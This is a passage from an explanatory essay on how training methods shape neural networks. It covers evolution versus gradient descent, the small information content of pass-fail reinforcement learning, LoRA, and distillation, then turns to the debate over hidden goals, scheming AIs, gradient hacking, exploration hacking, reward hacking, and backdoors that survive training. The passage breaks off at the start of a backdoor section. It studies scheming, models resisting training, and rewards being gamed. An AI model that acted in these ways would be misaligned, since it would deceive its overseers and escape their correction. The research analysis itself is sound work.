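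The two-weight network is an extreme case in which the architecture decides the outcome. Any weights that turn 1 into 3 also turn 2 into 6, whether they come from gradient descent, mutation or random guessing. If a network instead computes w·x + b, with both w and b adjustable, any pair that adds up to 3 fits the example. Gradient descent from zero changes both numbers equally and stops at 1.5 and 1.5, so an input of 2 gives 4.5. Guessing both numbers between −5 and 5 and keeping the pairs that fit gives outputs from 1 to 8 for the same input, again with an average of 4.5. When the architecture allows solutions with such different outputs, the search method affects which one a particular run finds.

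*Neural Redshift* also credits the architecture. Its experiments reproduced the guess-and-check result with a different loss, but not with an "unbiased learner" in place of the usual network. In ordinary networks, most random weights produce simple functions, and simple functions that fit the training data tend to generalize. Random guessing therefore rarely finds the solutions that fit the training data but generalize poorly.

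*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for deep networks. Suppose a small network explains the data, and we choose a larger network at random from all those that also fit the data. Given enough examples, the larger network will probably generalize, because it can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways. If the small network needs 5 neurons per layer and the large one has 100, those 5 neurons receive 500 of the 10,000 connections between two layers. The other 9,500 weights can take almost any value as long as the other 95 neurons don't affect those 5. In the proof, the number of examples needed grows with the number of constrained weights rather than the total, multiplied by a factor that depends on the small network's depth.

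The theorem covers random networks, but gradient descent can spend a long time at a solution that random choice would be unlikely to produce. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small network built like a language model on half of the 9,312 division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. It fitted its training problems within 1,000 steps but solved almost none of the others for tens of thousands more. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, it typically took 98,000 steps to solve the new problems. Adding the most effective version of their compression loss reduced that to 8,000. The architecture and data were the same, so the training method affected when the network generalized.

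Random networks that generalize could still be disorganized inside. In the 100-neuron example, 95 neurons per layer could compute nonsense that the other 5 don't use. Lehman and Stanley's widened networks had similar spare neurons, which made forgetting worse without changing the original picture. Do and colleagues argue that neatly organized solutions make up a smaller share of all solutions as networks get wider. Their calculation is rough because it relies on connections being exactly zero, which random continuous weights almost never are. The Picbreeder results concern internal structure and the guess-and-check results concern answers to new examples, so the two are compatible.

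### From pictures to goals

The evidence from large models is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. This could mean it had separate mechanisms for adding different things. GPT-4 got such sums right, but it could have done so with either one mechanism or several better ones.

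None of these sources tested the goals of a large model. If the Picbreeder result held for goals, two models could be equally honest in every test while one used a single mechanism for honesty and the other used separate ones for medicine, money and software. Training the first to be more honest about money would probably make it more honest about medicine too, while the same training might not have that effect on the second and could damage something unrelated. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that two networks can match on everything observed and still respond differently to an intervention, so behavior alone might not distinguish the two models. A single mechanism could also serve a bad goal, and the model might then pursue that goal more consistently.

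If the guess-and-check result held for goals, switching from gradients to evolution would rarely change what a model wanted, as long as the architecture, data and reward stayed the same. The greater precision of gradients would mainly speed up training. Pope, Yudkowsky and Soares would then have less reason to argue about precision and more reason to ask which goals fit the training data and how many weight settings produce each one. In the sugar example, the learner would probably develop whichever desire more weight settings produced, for sweetness or for nourishment, even if it was the wrong one.

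## Reinforcement learning from one verdict per attempt

Choosing one picture out of 15 on Picbreeder supplied at most 3.9 bits. Many language models learn to reason from even less, at most one bit per attempt. Developers give the model a math problem or a programming task, let it write thousands of words, and have a program check whether the result is right. That verdict is the only information about success used to update the weights. The training still uses backpropagation, which computes a derivative for every weight, so an exact method can work from a very coarse signal.

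### One number times an exact gradient

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the whole is the sum of the logarithms of the parts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the policy gradient for one sampled answer as

gradient estimate = (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎)

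Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t, and π is the probability the model assigned to that token given everything before it. R is the reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline b is roughly the reward the model usually gets, and R − b is the advantage. GRPO's baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same question.

The formula comes from the average reward, J = Σ π(y) R(y), summed over all possible answers y. The derivative of π(y) equals π(y) times the derivative of log π(y), so

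∇J = Σ π(y) · R(y) · ∇ log π(y)

which is the average of R · ∇ log π over the answers the model samples. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer leaves this average unchanged and can reduce the noise. The estimate is therefore right on average, like the one from weight perturbation. The reward itself never has to be differentiable, so the checker can be any program.

Backpropagation computes the sum of derivatives exactly. This sum is the same whether the answer was right or wrong, and the verdict only sets the number that multiplies it.

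### A wrong step on the way to a right answer

Suppose the question is whether 63 is a prime number, and the model writes three steps:

1. 63 ends in 3.
2. Every number that ends in 3 is divisible by 3.
3. So 63 is not prime.

The second step is false because 13 isn't divisible by 3, but the final answer is right because 63 happens to be. If the model gets half of such questions right, the baseline is 0.5 and the advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

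To keep the arithmetic short, we can treat each step as a single choice with its own adjustable score, which the S-shaped logistic function turns into a probability p. The derivative of log p with respect to the score is 1 − p.

| Step | True? | Probability | Derivative | Derivative × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 ends in 3 | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.10 |
| Numbers ending in 3 are divisible by 3 | no | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
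| So 63 is not prime | yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.05 |

All three derivatives are exact, and the false step has the largest one because the model's choice was least certain there. With a learning rate of 1, the false step's probability rises from 50% to about 56%.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this problem "sucking supervision through a straw" on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He said that if an attempt ends in the right answer, training reinforces every wrong turn along the way.

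More attempts can correct this. Of the nine two-digit numbers that end in 3, the false rule gives the right answer only for 33, 63 and 93. It fails on the other six, and the advantage of −0.5 makes the rule less likely. But those failures also lower the probability of the true observation that the number ends in 3, and the model needs many attempts to separate the two effects.

The noise gets worse as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes a single advantage shared by every token as a crude approximation that still works for shorter attempts. In one setup the survey cites, an agent that fixes software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If a wrong command on turn 3 ruins the attempt, the dozens of sensible actions after it get the same penalty.

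Records of attempts can fail to show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent edits a file whenever a hidden setting is on, leaves the file alone whenever the setting is off, and always succeeds. The edit may have been necessary when the setting was on, or it may have made no difference then but would have caused a failure with the setting off. Both explanations fit the record, so one would have to restore the same hidden state and try both actions to find out.

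### Counting the bits

A pass-fail verdict carries more information the harder it is to predict. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, each verdict gives 1 bit of information, the maximum. At 1%, it gives an average of 0.08 bits, because the verdict is almost always "wrong" and therefore predictable.

In a 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Dwarkesh Patel compared this with being shown the right answer. If the answer is a single token that the model gave probability p, seeing it supplies −log₂ p bits.

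| Chance of the right token | Bits from seeing the right token | Bits from a right-or-wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The verdict is the better source of information when the success rate is above 50%. But Patel argues that raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computation as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so a model that started from nothing would spend most of its training where verdicts provide almost no information. The updates would also be erratic. At a success rate of 1%, 32 attempts at a problem all fail 72% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that problem under GRPO, because no answer beat the average. This is why developers choose problems of suitable difficulty, and it may be why training a model against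 a copy of itself has worked so well in games, since an equally good opponent keeps the success rate near 50%.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) adds the length of the attempts to the calculation. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so it gains information from every token. Ord estimates this gain at up to 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 bits late in pre-training. The later figure is consistent with GPT-4's size. With roughly 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens, GPT-4 had room to store about 3 bits per token.

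In reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems, an attempt took more than 10,000 tokens and supplied at most 1 bit of information. Pre-training on the same number of tokens would supply about 30,000 bits. For tasks that take an agent a million tokens, pre-training would supply millions of times as many bits as reinforcement learning.

Ord warns that these are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either source. Giving partial credit for attempts could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. The bits also differ in value, since the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little. Ord guessed that reinforcement learning would deepen the abilities that developers train for, but add less breadth than pre-training did.

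### Thirteen adjustable numbers

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a model shouldn't need to change much to learn from it. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman, tested this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For each table of weights in the model, LoRA trains two thin tables and adds their product to the original weights, which stay frozen. At rank 1, the smallest setting, a 4,096 by 4,096 table gets 8,192 adjustable numbers.

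One experiment used about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the verdicts supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, almost ten times as many, and training only the adapter worked as well as training all the weights. When the model instead learned to copy large collections of worked answers, which supply information at every token, training small adapters did worse than training all the weights.

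Schulman also proves the limit. The attempt fixes the direction of the update before the verdict arrives, so the update carries no more information about the reward than the advantage does. This holds for policy gradients, but other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as those that train a model to predict its surroundings, could learn far more from each attempt.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer numbers in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method uses the model's weights and some random numbers to fix a few directions in advance, and training sets only how far to move along each. With reinforcement learning on 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, a Qwen model of about 7 billion parameters reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It reached 83% when the same 13 numbers were trained to copy worked solutions.

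The size of the gain on GSM8K is unclear, because the paper gives the model's starting score as 76% in one place and 88% in another. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Training all 7.6 billion numbers in the model raised its average score on six sets of math problems from 40.3% to 55.2%. Training only 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised it to 50.1%, which is about two thirds of the improvement.

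A 26-byte update is too small to hold much mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Llama models improved less than Qwen models from very small updates, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training. All the tests were in mathematics.

Two other papers from 2026 also found that the changes are simple. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained small adapters to imitate models already trained with reinforcement learning. With 100 problems and less than 0.5% of the parameters, the adapters matched those models on two math tests. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that the weights move almost in a straight line during training. Extending the line from the first 15% of a run produced models that matched or beat the fully trained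 ones on math tests.

These results fit the bit-counting argument but don't confirm it. If a small adapter is limited by how much information it can hold, a denser reward should need a larger adapter. In a 2026 Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis tried rewards for the whole answer, for each step and for each token, and rank 1 was enough for all three. But each run had only 1,600 attempts, so even the densest reward may not have provided enough information to fill the smallest adapter. The number of parameters also isn't all that matters, since Kazakov (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, reports that some LoRA runs collapsed while other adapters with similarly few parameters stayed stable.

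### Few bits, well aimed

Beren Millidge at first agreed with Ord's reasoning but found it hard to reconcile with how well reinforcement learning works. Reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which pre-training can't do. In practice, policy gradients also do better than training a model to copy its own successful answers. Copying provides information at every token, so it should easily win if the number of bits were decisive.

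Millidge's explanation, from July 2026, is that the few bits are specifically about success at the task. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting every word of a solution, although most of the words have little to do with whether the solution works, which is all a verdict measures. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that when a model samples many answers, the features that lead to success recur with high rewards, while the irrelevant ones cancel out. A single worked solution does not indicate which features matter.

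These few bits are enough because the pre-trained model is already close to what the task needs. Choosing one of a thousand ways of working that a model already has takes only about 10 bits. Learning a language from scratch takes vastly more, and Millidge agrees with Patel that reinforcement learning can't supply that many. Pre-training must first raise the success rate enough for verdicts to be informative.

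I find no real contradiction between Ord and Millidge here, since one is counting bits and the other is asking what they are about.

Millidge's argument also assumes that the reward describes the intended task perfectly. In the example of 63, the verdict was correct but still reinforced a false rule, because the reward depended only on success, not on how it was achieved.

### Grading every step

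Developers have tried to make the signal denser in two main ways. A process reward gives each step its own grade, so an ideal grader would penalize the false rule and approve the other two steps. On-policy distillation has a stronger model, the teacher, judge each token of the student's own attempt. The advantage of a token is then

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the teacher gives the three steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.01 and 0.99. With the student's probabilities from before, the advantages are:

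| Step | One verdict | Ideal process reward | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 ends in 3 | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| Numbers ending in 3 are divisible by 3 | +0.5 | −1 | −3.9 |
| So 63 is not prime | +0.5 | +1 | +0.1 |

Ideal graders are hard to find. *RAPID* (2025) cites a finding by the Chinese company DeepSeek that process rewards may not help, because it is difficult to predict whether an unfinished solution is on the right track. A language model used as the grader can also give high marks to nonsense. Karpathy described a run in which the model being trained suddenly got perfect marks for solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", because the grader had never seen such text. Developers can train a grader to reject one such string, but other strings that get full marks remain.

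In the runs by Gernitis, the process reward came from a model that judged how plausible each step looked, without seeing the correct answer. The training added up the rewards for all the remaining steps, so attempts with many steps produced very large updates. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 48%, then fell to zero as the model filled its allotted space with reasoning and never gave an answer.

Distillation has gone better. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Kevin Lu trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. Training on 5,120 graded attempts at a single math problem was enough to bring a student close to its teacher. But distillation requires a teacher that has already been trained. Lu concludes that most of the effort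 in reinforcement learning goes into searching for a good strategy, and that passing the strategy on takes little computation.

Several developers now divide the work this way. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialists, partly with reinforcement learning, and then distilling them into one model. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same procedure with seven specialists and the pass-fail rewards switched off during distillation. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the other models whose developers have reported using this kind of distillation.

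A teacher's signal is more detailed than a verdict, but it measures how closely the student matches the teacher. In Gernitis's comparison, distillation raised accuracy to 43%, while reinforcement learning from the verdict raised it to 52%. The verdict came from checking the answer, whereas the teacher's signal could favor a well-written wrong answer.

### Two rules, one verdict

Suppose the training questions include only 33, 63 and 93. The false rule about endings now works every time. So does a correct rule, which adds up the digits and checks whether the sum is divisible by 3. Let a model start with the false rule in 8% of its attempts, the correct rule in 2%, and something that fails in the other 90%. If each approach has its own adjustable score, one can work out where the average policy gradient leads in very small steps:

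| Approach | Before training | When 99% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| False rule about endings | 8% | 97.9% |
| Correct rule about digits | 2% | 1.1% |
| Something that fails | 90% | 1.0% |

The two rules got identical verdicts throughout, yet a lead of 4 to 1 grew to almost 90 to 1. The policy gradient changes an approach's score in proportion to how often the model tries it, so when two approaches both succeed, the more common one increases its lead. Patel suspects that something like this makes reasoning models uneven, because a model easily finds a shortcut that matches the type of problem to a familiar method and soon relies on it, but rarely samples a more general way of thinking.

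The same should apply to motives, though none of these experiments measured them. A model might write code that passes its tests because it is trying to produce working software, or because it is trying to pass tests. As long as the tests are good, both motives get the same one-bit verdict. Which motive training strengthens depends largely on the model's existing inclinations, which come from pre-training and earlier fine-tuning.

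Adding 13 and 43 to the training set would make the false rule fail, and with enough attempts, training should favor the correct one. To do the same for motives, developers would need tasks on which the better and worse motives lead to different results, a checker that can distinguish those results, and a model that at least sometimes acts on the better motive.

The total amount of information can still be large. DeepSeek trained the R1-Zero model on 5.3 million attempts, which could have supplied up to 5.3 million bits. That is far more than Worden's disputed limit of 80,000 bits for what human evolution added to the brain's design. Reinforcement learning could therefore greatly shape a model's motives wherever the verdicts depend on those motives.

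With distillation, the teacher would determine which rule the student learned. A teacher that used the digit rule would correct the student at the token where it went wrong, even if 63 were the only question, but one that had learned the false rule would pass that on just as efficiently.

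## The claim that gradient descent leaves no room for hidden goals

A model could have a worse hidden motive than wanting to pass tests. It might do good work only so that people trust it while it plans something they would never accept. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that training would remove a secret plan of that kind. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, and the precision of gradient descent is one of their main reasons. The argument has four steps:

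1. Backpropagation calculates how every weight affects performance, including any weights that take part in a secret plan.
2. A secret plan needs circuitry, meaning a group of weights that work together.
3. That circuitry does nothing to earn reward, so the network would perform better if those weights did something useful.
4. The gradient therefore favors taking the plan apart and reusing its weights, and many small updates eventually do so.

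Belrose published an earlier version of this argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), which calls gradient descent "almost impossible to trick". It supports step 3 differently, arguing that gradient descent tends to find the simplest solution that performs well and that plotting murder doesn't help a model get good ratings from people. This reasoning works only if honest motives are simpler than secret ones, whereas the argument about reusing weights requires the network to be short of capacity.

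### What "white box" means

Pope and Belrose call AIs "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes". They mean that the training algorithm has access to the network's insides, whether or not any person understands them. On the two-weight network, backpropagation was a white-box method because it used w2 to calculate the change to w1, while weight perturbation was a black-box method because it used only the loss. Parents and teachers are similarly limited to black-box methods, since they can reward a child's behavior but can't calculate a change for each synapse.

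Nate Soares replied that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them. Soares also expected that research into how networks work would show people how to build more capable AIs before it showed them how to align those AIs. Pope answered that Soares had misread the essay. Pope said that white-box optimization controls a system better than black-box optimization does, even if the person running it has no idea how the system works.

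Pope is right about what the essay claims, and a gradient is no less exact when nobody can interpret it. But people need some understanding to check step 3, which is a claim about what a plan's circuitry contributes to performance. Without that understanding, they can see that the loss went down but not which motives lowered it.

In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes suggests that everyone stop using the terms "black box" and "white box". It might take decades to find a satisfying explanation of why a language model reliably answers "apple" instead of "banana", whereas engineers could soon explain why an airplane pitches left in thin air. Yet anyone with the model can read all its weights and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain. Byrnes thinks both sides should accept these facts, and that neither alone should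 make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

White-box optimization also doesn't always bring a model closer to what people want. In the experiment with brief answers, some GRPO runs hacked the flawed reward, but evolution strategies, which are a black-box method in this sense, never did.

### A desire kept secret for years

Byrnes objects that people can hold a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that millions of thoughts in the meantime don't necessarily overwrite it. So the argument fails for human brains. Byrnes guesses that this is because brains mostly adjust desires by temporal-difference learning, which relies on reward prediction errors and which Byrnes considers much cruder than gradient descent.

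Belrose asked in reply why anyone would expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how Byrnes knew that it wasn't doing so. Both questions are fair, but the first creates a problem for Belrose's own argument. If a desire can survive in a person because it never leads to anything that gets punished, the crudeness of the brain's learning rule may have little to do with its survival. A desire in an AI could survive exact gradients for the same reason.

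Pope and Belrose also argue that parents and teachers have only crude tools, yet most children grow up fairly kind, so developers with much better tools should do at least as well. Byrnes thinks this gives parents too much credit. He finds it almost as absurd to say that society shapes children into kind adults as to say that it shapes them into adults with four-chambered hearts. Evolution supplied drives that make most people want to fit in and care about others. Byrnes estimates that the drives related to compassion would take hundreds of lines of simplified code to write down, and nobody knows what that code is. Feedback from human raters instead gives an AI an approximation of what adults prefer. That might be good enough, but the success of child-rearing is weak evidence that it is.

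More broadly, Byrnes objects that the essay assumes future AI will be trained like the chatbots of 2023, first to predict human text and then through fine-tuning on human feedback. Byrnes expects the most powerful AIs to work more like brains and to keep changing their weights as they think. Developers can test today's models thousands of times from the same starting point, but an AI that learns continuously would be slightly different after reading a newspaper, so earlier tests would be less reliable.

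Belrose said that the argument holds wherever developers use white-box optimization, not only for AIs like language models. To address continuous learning, developers could let an AI learn in various environments and test what happens. Since 2023, developers have added much more reinforcement learning to training, but they still use backpropagation. The added reinforcement learning makes step 3 more doubtful, because many rewards now depend only on whether the final answer is right.

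### What a secret costs

A gradient can remove a secret plan only if the plan makes the training loss worse, and the speed of removal depends on how much worse. Take a model that acts on an honest motive in half of its attempts and on a hidden one in the other half. As with the two divisibility rules, let each motive have its own adjustable score. The hidden motive earns slightly less reward because planning takes effort. With a learning rate of 1, the average policy gradient needs about this many updates to cut the hidden motive to 1% of attempts:

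| Reward lost to the hidden motive | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 540 |
| 0.01 | 5,400 |
| 0.001 | 54,000 |
| 0 | never |

These figures assume that the average reward for each motive is known exactly. In practice, training has to estimate the averages from pass-fail verdicts. If both motives succeed about 90% of the time, the typical chance error is larger than a difference of 0.001 until the model has made about 180,000 attempts with each.

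So the argument is strong for plans that interfere with the task but weak for plans that take little computation. A model that writes 10,000 tokens on a math problem could spend 100 of them thinking about its long-term plans, and a checker that looks only at the final answer wouldn't penalize it. Large networks also seem to have spare capacity. The experiments with evolution strategies suggested that most directions in weight space barely affect the reward, which leaves plenty of room for circuitry that does nothing useful.

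If a goal never affects the model's behavior in training, the loss provides no gradient to change it, which is how a planted backdoor can survive. Weight decay might still erode circuitry that the loss doesn't maintain, but it would shrink those weights regardless of the goal they serve.

A hidden goal could be part of why the model performs well. In *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), Mikhail Samin imagines an AI that wants something unrelated to humanity and understands that it must score well to get it. Gradient descent would make this AI better at scoring well but would not push it toward a different ultimate goal. The same circuitry would do the planning and produce the good answers, so removing it would increase the loss.

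### How many goals fit good behavior?

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines this possibility at length. Carlsmith defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. If performing well is a good way to gain power, almost any long-term goal could motivate an AI to do so, whether it wants to prove theorems or fill the world with paper clips. The honest motives that lead to equally good performance are much more specific.

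Training might happen to produce such a goal early on and then reinforce it because it works. Or, once the model understands that it is in training, gradient descent might improve the model's score most easily by turning it into a schemer. Carlsmith doubts that small updates could always make that change, since each step would have to increase the reward.

Carlsmith also gives reasons why training might work against schemers. Before a model understands its situation, training penalizes a bad goal whenever that goal leads the model to sacrifice reward. Later, a schemer has to work out why good behavior serves its goal and keep checking for chances to escape, which takes effort that an honest model can put into the task. A schemer's goal might be simpler, because so many different goals could lead to scheming. But both kinds of model need detailed concepts of honesty and human values to do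 their work, so this advantage is probably small. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer substantially more than a simpler goal helps it.

Developers could make a hidden goal more of a burden for a model by putting the model under time pressure or making real opportunities to escape hard to tell from traps. They could also use shorter tasks, which give a model less reason to develop long-term goals.

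A schemer's goal may still change during training. If every long-term goal leads to the same good behavior, the zero gradient that keeps training from removing the hidden goal also does nothing to hold it in place, so it could drift to another goal. This makes scheming a less reliable way to preserve a goal, though it doesn't make the new goal any better for people.

Overall, Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance that training a somewhat better-than-human, goal-directed AI with the methods of the time would produce a schemer.

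In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope put the probability at perhaps 0.1% or less. They compare Carlsmith's reasoning with an argument that every neural network should fail on new examples. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit those 992 problems and get most of the others wrong has hundreds of millions of digits, yet trained networks generalize. Researchers have also constructed networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data, and these lie close to the good networks that gradient descent finds.

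This is a good objection to counting goals as if each were equally likely. Mingard and colleagues' results also suggested counting weight settings instead of functions, and nobody has done that for goals. But the new addition problems were of the same kind as the training problems. A situation in which an AI could really take power may differ from everything in its training, and success at addition is weak evidence of what a network will do there.

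Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal separate from its behavior. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Either aim catches the same flies, so natural selection can't favor one over the other. Belrose and Pope say this doesn't matter as long as the frog behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet. In their view, a system whose behavior is aligned has the right goals in every way that matters in practice.

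That works for frogs in a pond where flies are the only black dots. If someone drops lead pellets around the frog, the difference between flies and black dots starts to matter. People who worry about hidden goals expect AIs to face a similar situation once the AIs have more power.

In a reply below the essay, Carlsmith compared the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it would be strange to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. Learning that he chose golf over a movie, despite there being more theaters than golf courses, would barely change our guess. Evidence about his taste in food would change it more, and similarly, evidence that gradient descent disfavors scheming would be a reason for comfort.

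Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of that sort. They argue that networks seem biased toward short chains of computation and toward outputs that change little when the input changes a little. Scheming takes a long chain of reasoning and a sudden change of behavior when an opportunity comes. But today's models can write out their reasoning over thousands of tokens, so a long chain no longer has to fit into a single pass through the network.

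Matthew Barnett, who agreed that counting goals is weak evidence, raised a simpler worry in the same discussion, that developers might reward scheming by mistake. Belrose saw no need to address this without a concrete proposal for how it would happen. But any reward that scores a successful deception the same as an honest success would be an example, and a more precise optimizer would follow it more closely. Ajeya Cotra makes a related point in the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. If doing whatever earns reward is the best strategy, expecting a powerful model not to find it amounts to predicting a specific way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. Cotra would want to see researchers make many such predictions correctly before relying on one.

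### Could a model protect its goals from the gradient?

The hidden goal discussed so far persists as long as no gradient acts on it. Some researchers have asked whether a model, or a part of one, could actively influence its own updates to keep its goals, which they call gradient hacking. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that a model probably can't do this for long under ideal gradient descent on a fixed set of data. Its author had tried to build toy examples by hand and failed.

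Suppose one part of a network makes another part give wrong answers. Backpropagation calculates how every weight involved affects the error, and the next update changes all of them at once. The update weakens the interfering part, its inputs and its connections to the rest of the network, and makes the other part less sensitive to interference.

A model also can't avoid an update through threats or bargains, because the gradient depends only on how the loss changes with tiny changes to the current weights. The model gets no credit for having done well earlier or for promising to do better later. If it arranges for its performance to collapse when the weights move a little further, the update still happens, and later updates repair the damage.

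Conjecture contrasts this with genetic algorithms, which accept any change that improves performance and don't look for the best one. A small example shows how much difference this can make. Say that a network stores a setting twice, as a = 1 and b = 1, and outputs the average of the two copies. The target is 3, and the network does much worse if the copies disagree:

L = ½(average − 3)² + 50(a − b)²

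The loss starts at 2. A mutation that raises only a by 0.1 increases the loss to 2.40, so selection works against it. Raising both copies by 0.1 would lower the loss to 1.81, but that requires two matching mutations at once. The gradient is (−1, −1), so gradient descent raises both copies on its first step. A second copy therefore protects the setting from mutations of this size but not from gradient descent.

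This is the strongest part of the case for precision, but it concerns parts of a network that make the loss worse. If a hidden aim leads to good performance, the gradient creates no pressure to remove it, so the aim can persist without any means of resisting the gradient.

### Genes that cheat

Genes sometimes subvert natural selection. An animal normally carries two versions of each gene and passes each one to half of its sperm or eggs, but some genes bias this process in their own favor, which biologists call meiotic drive. In *R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)* (2015), Zanders and Malik explain that such genes can spread even if they harm the organism.

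*Segregation Distorter*, a well-studied driver in fruit flies, destroys sperm that carry the rival chromosome if that chromosome has enough copies of a certain DNA sequence. The mouse t-haplotype works like a poison with an antidote, disabling sperm that lack the haplotype. The poison and the antidote have to stay together, because if the shuffling of genes between generations separated them, a chromosome could end up with the poison alone and disable all the sperm, including those that carry it. *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype* (2022) explains that this is why sperm killers are usually in parts of the genome where little shuffling occurs.

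The advantage can outweigh a lot of harm. Suppose a rare driver gets into 95% of a male carrier's working sperm but the usual 50% of a female's eggs. If carriers of both sexes have a fraction s fewer offspring than other animals, the driver's frequency changes each generation by a factor of

(0.95 + 0.5) × (1 − s)

The driver spreads whenever this is above 1, so it can spread even while reducing its carriers' offspring by up to 31%. The measured harms can be wide-ranging. Bradshaw, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found in *The metabolic costs of meiotic drive* that stalk-eyed flies with a driving X chromosome produced energy less efficiently and ate more to compensate. The likely cause was harmful mutations that had built up on the chromosome because it rarely exchanges DNA with other X chromosomes.

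Drivers don't usually take over a population, though. *Segregation Distorter* is in most fruit fly populations, but always at a frequency below 10%, according to *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter in a natural population* (2025). Lower fitness in carriers, resistant rival chromosomes and suppressor genes elsewhere in the genome can all hold a driver back. *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* (2025) describes the resulting arms races, in which new drivers and new suppressors repeatedly evolve in response to each other.

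Meiotic drive is good evidence that selection can be subverted, but poor evidence that gradients can be. A meiotic driver succeeds because selection favors genes that leave more copies, and a gene can do that without helping the animal. Weights in a neural network are not selected this way. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the same loss for every weight, so a circuit that made the network 31% worse would face pressure to change even if it tended to preserve itself.

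### When the model helps produce its own training data

Conjecture limits its argument to training on fixed data, such as text that people have already written. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become the data, so the model has some influence over what the gradient can reinforce.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models deliberately trained to resist reinforcement learning could do so in some settings. It also showed that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back their exploration when they know enough about their training. The experiment with deliberately trained models shows that exact derivatives alone don't prevent a model from resisting, though not that ordinary training would produce such resistance.

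White-box access also gives developers tools that breeders and parents lack. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests a method that steers what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of added weights, which developers can then remove. This method supports Pope and Belrose's view that access to the weights makes AIs easier to control.

The method may also help with cheating that nobody detects. If the removable weights have already made the undetected cheating likely, those attempts produce smaller updates to the weights that developers keep. But this depends on detected and undetected cheating having enough in common, and the method sometimes failed to remove the behavior. The test with a larger model on multi-turn tasks was also a single experiment with one run per method. And the method needs a detector to find some cheating,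 so it can't help with a model that behaves well throughout training, for whatever reason.

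## Backdoored models: behaviour that training never triggers

A model that behaves well throughout training may still behave badly in a situation that training never included. Researchers study this by planting backdoors in models, which are behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. Because they know the trigger, they can train the model further and then check whether the behaviour is still there.

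### A gradient of exactly zero

Take a network with one input x and two parts:

f(x) = w·x + v·relu(t·x − b)

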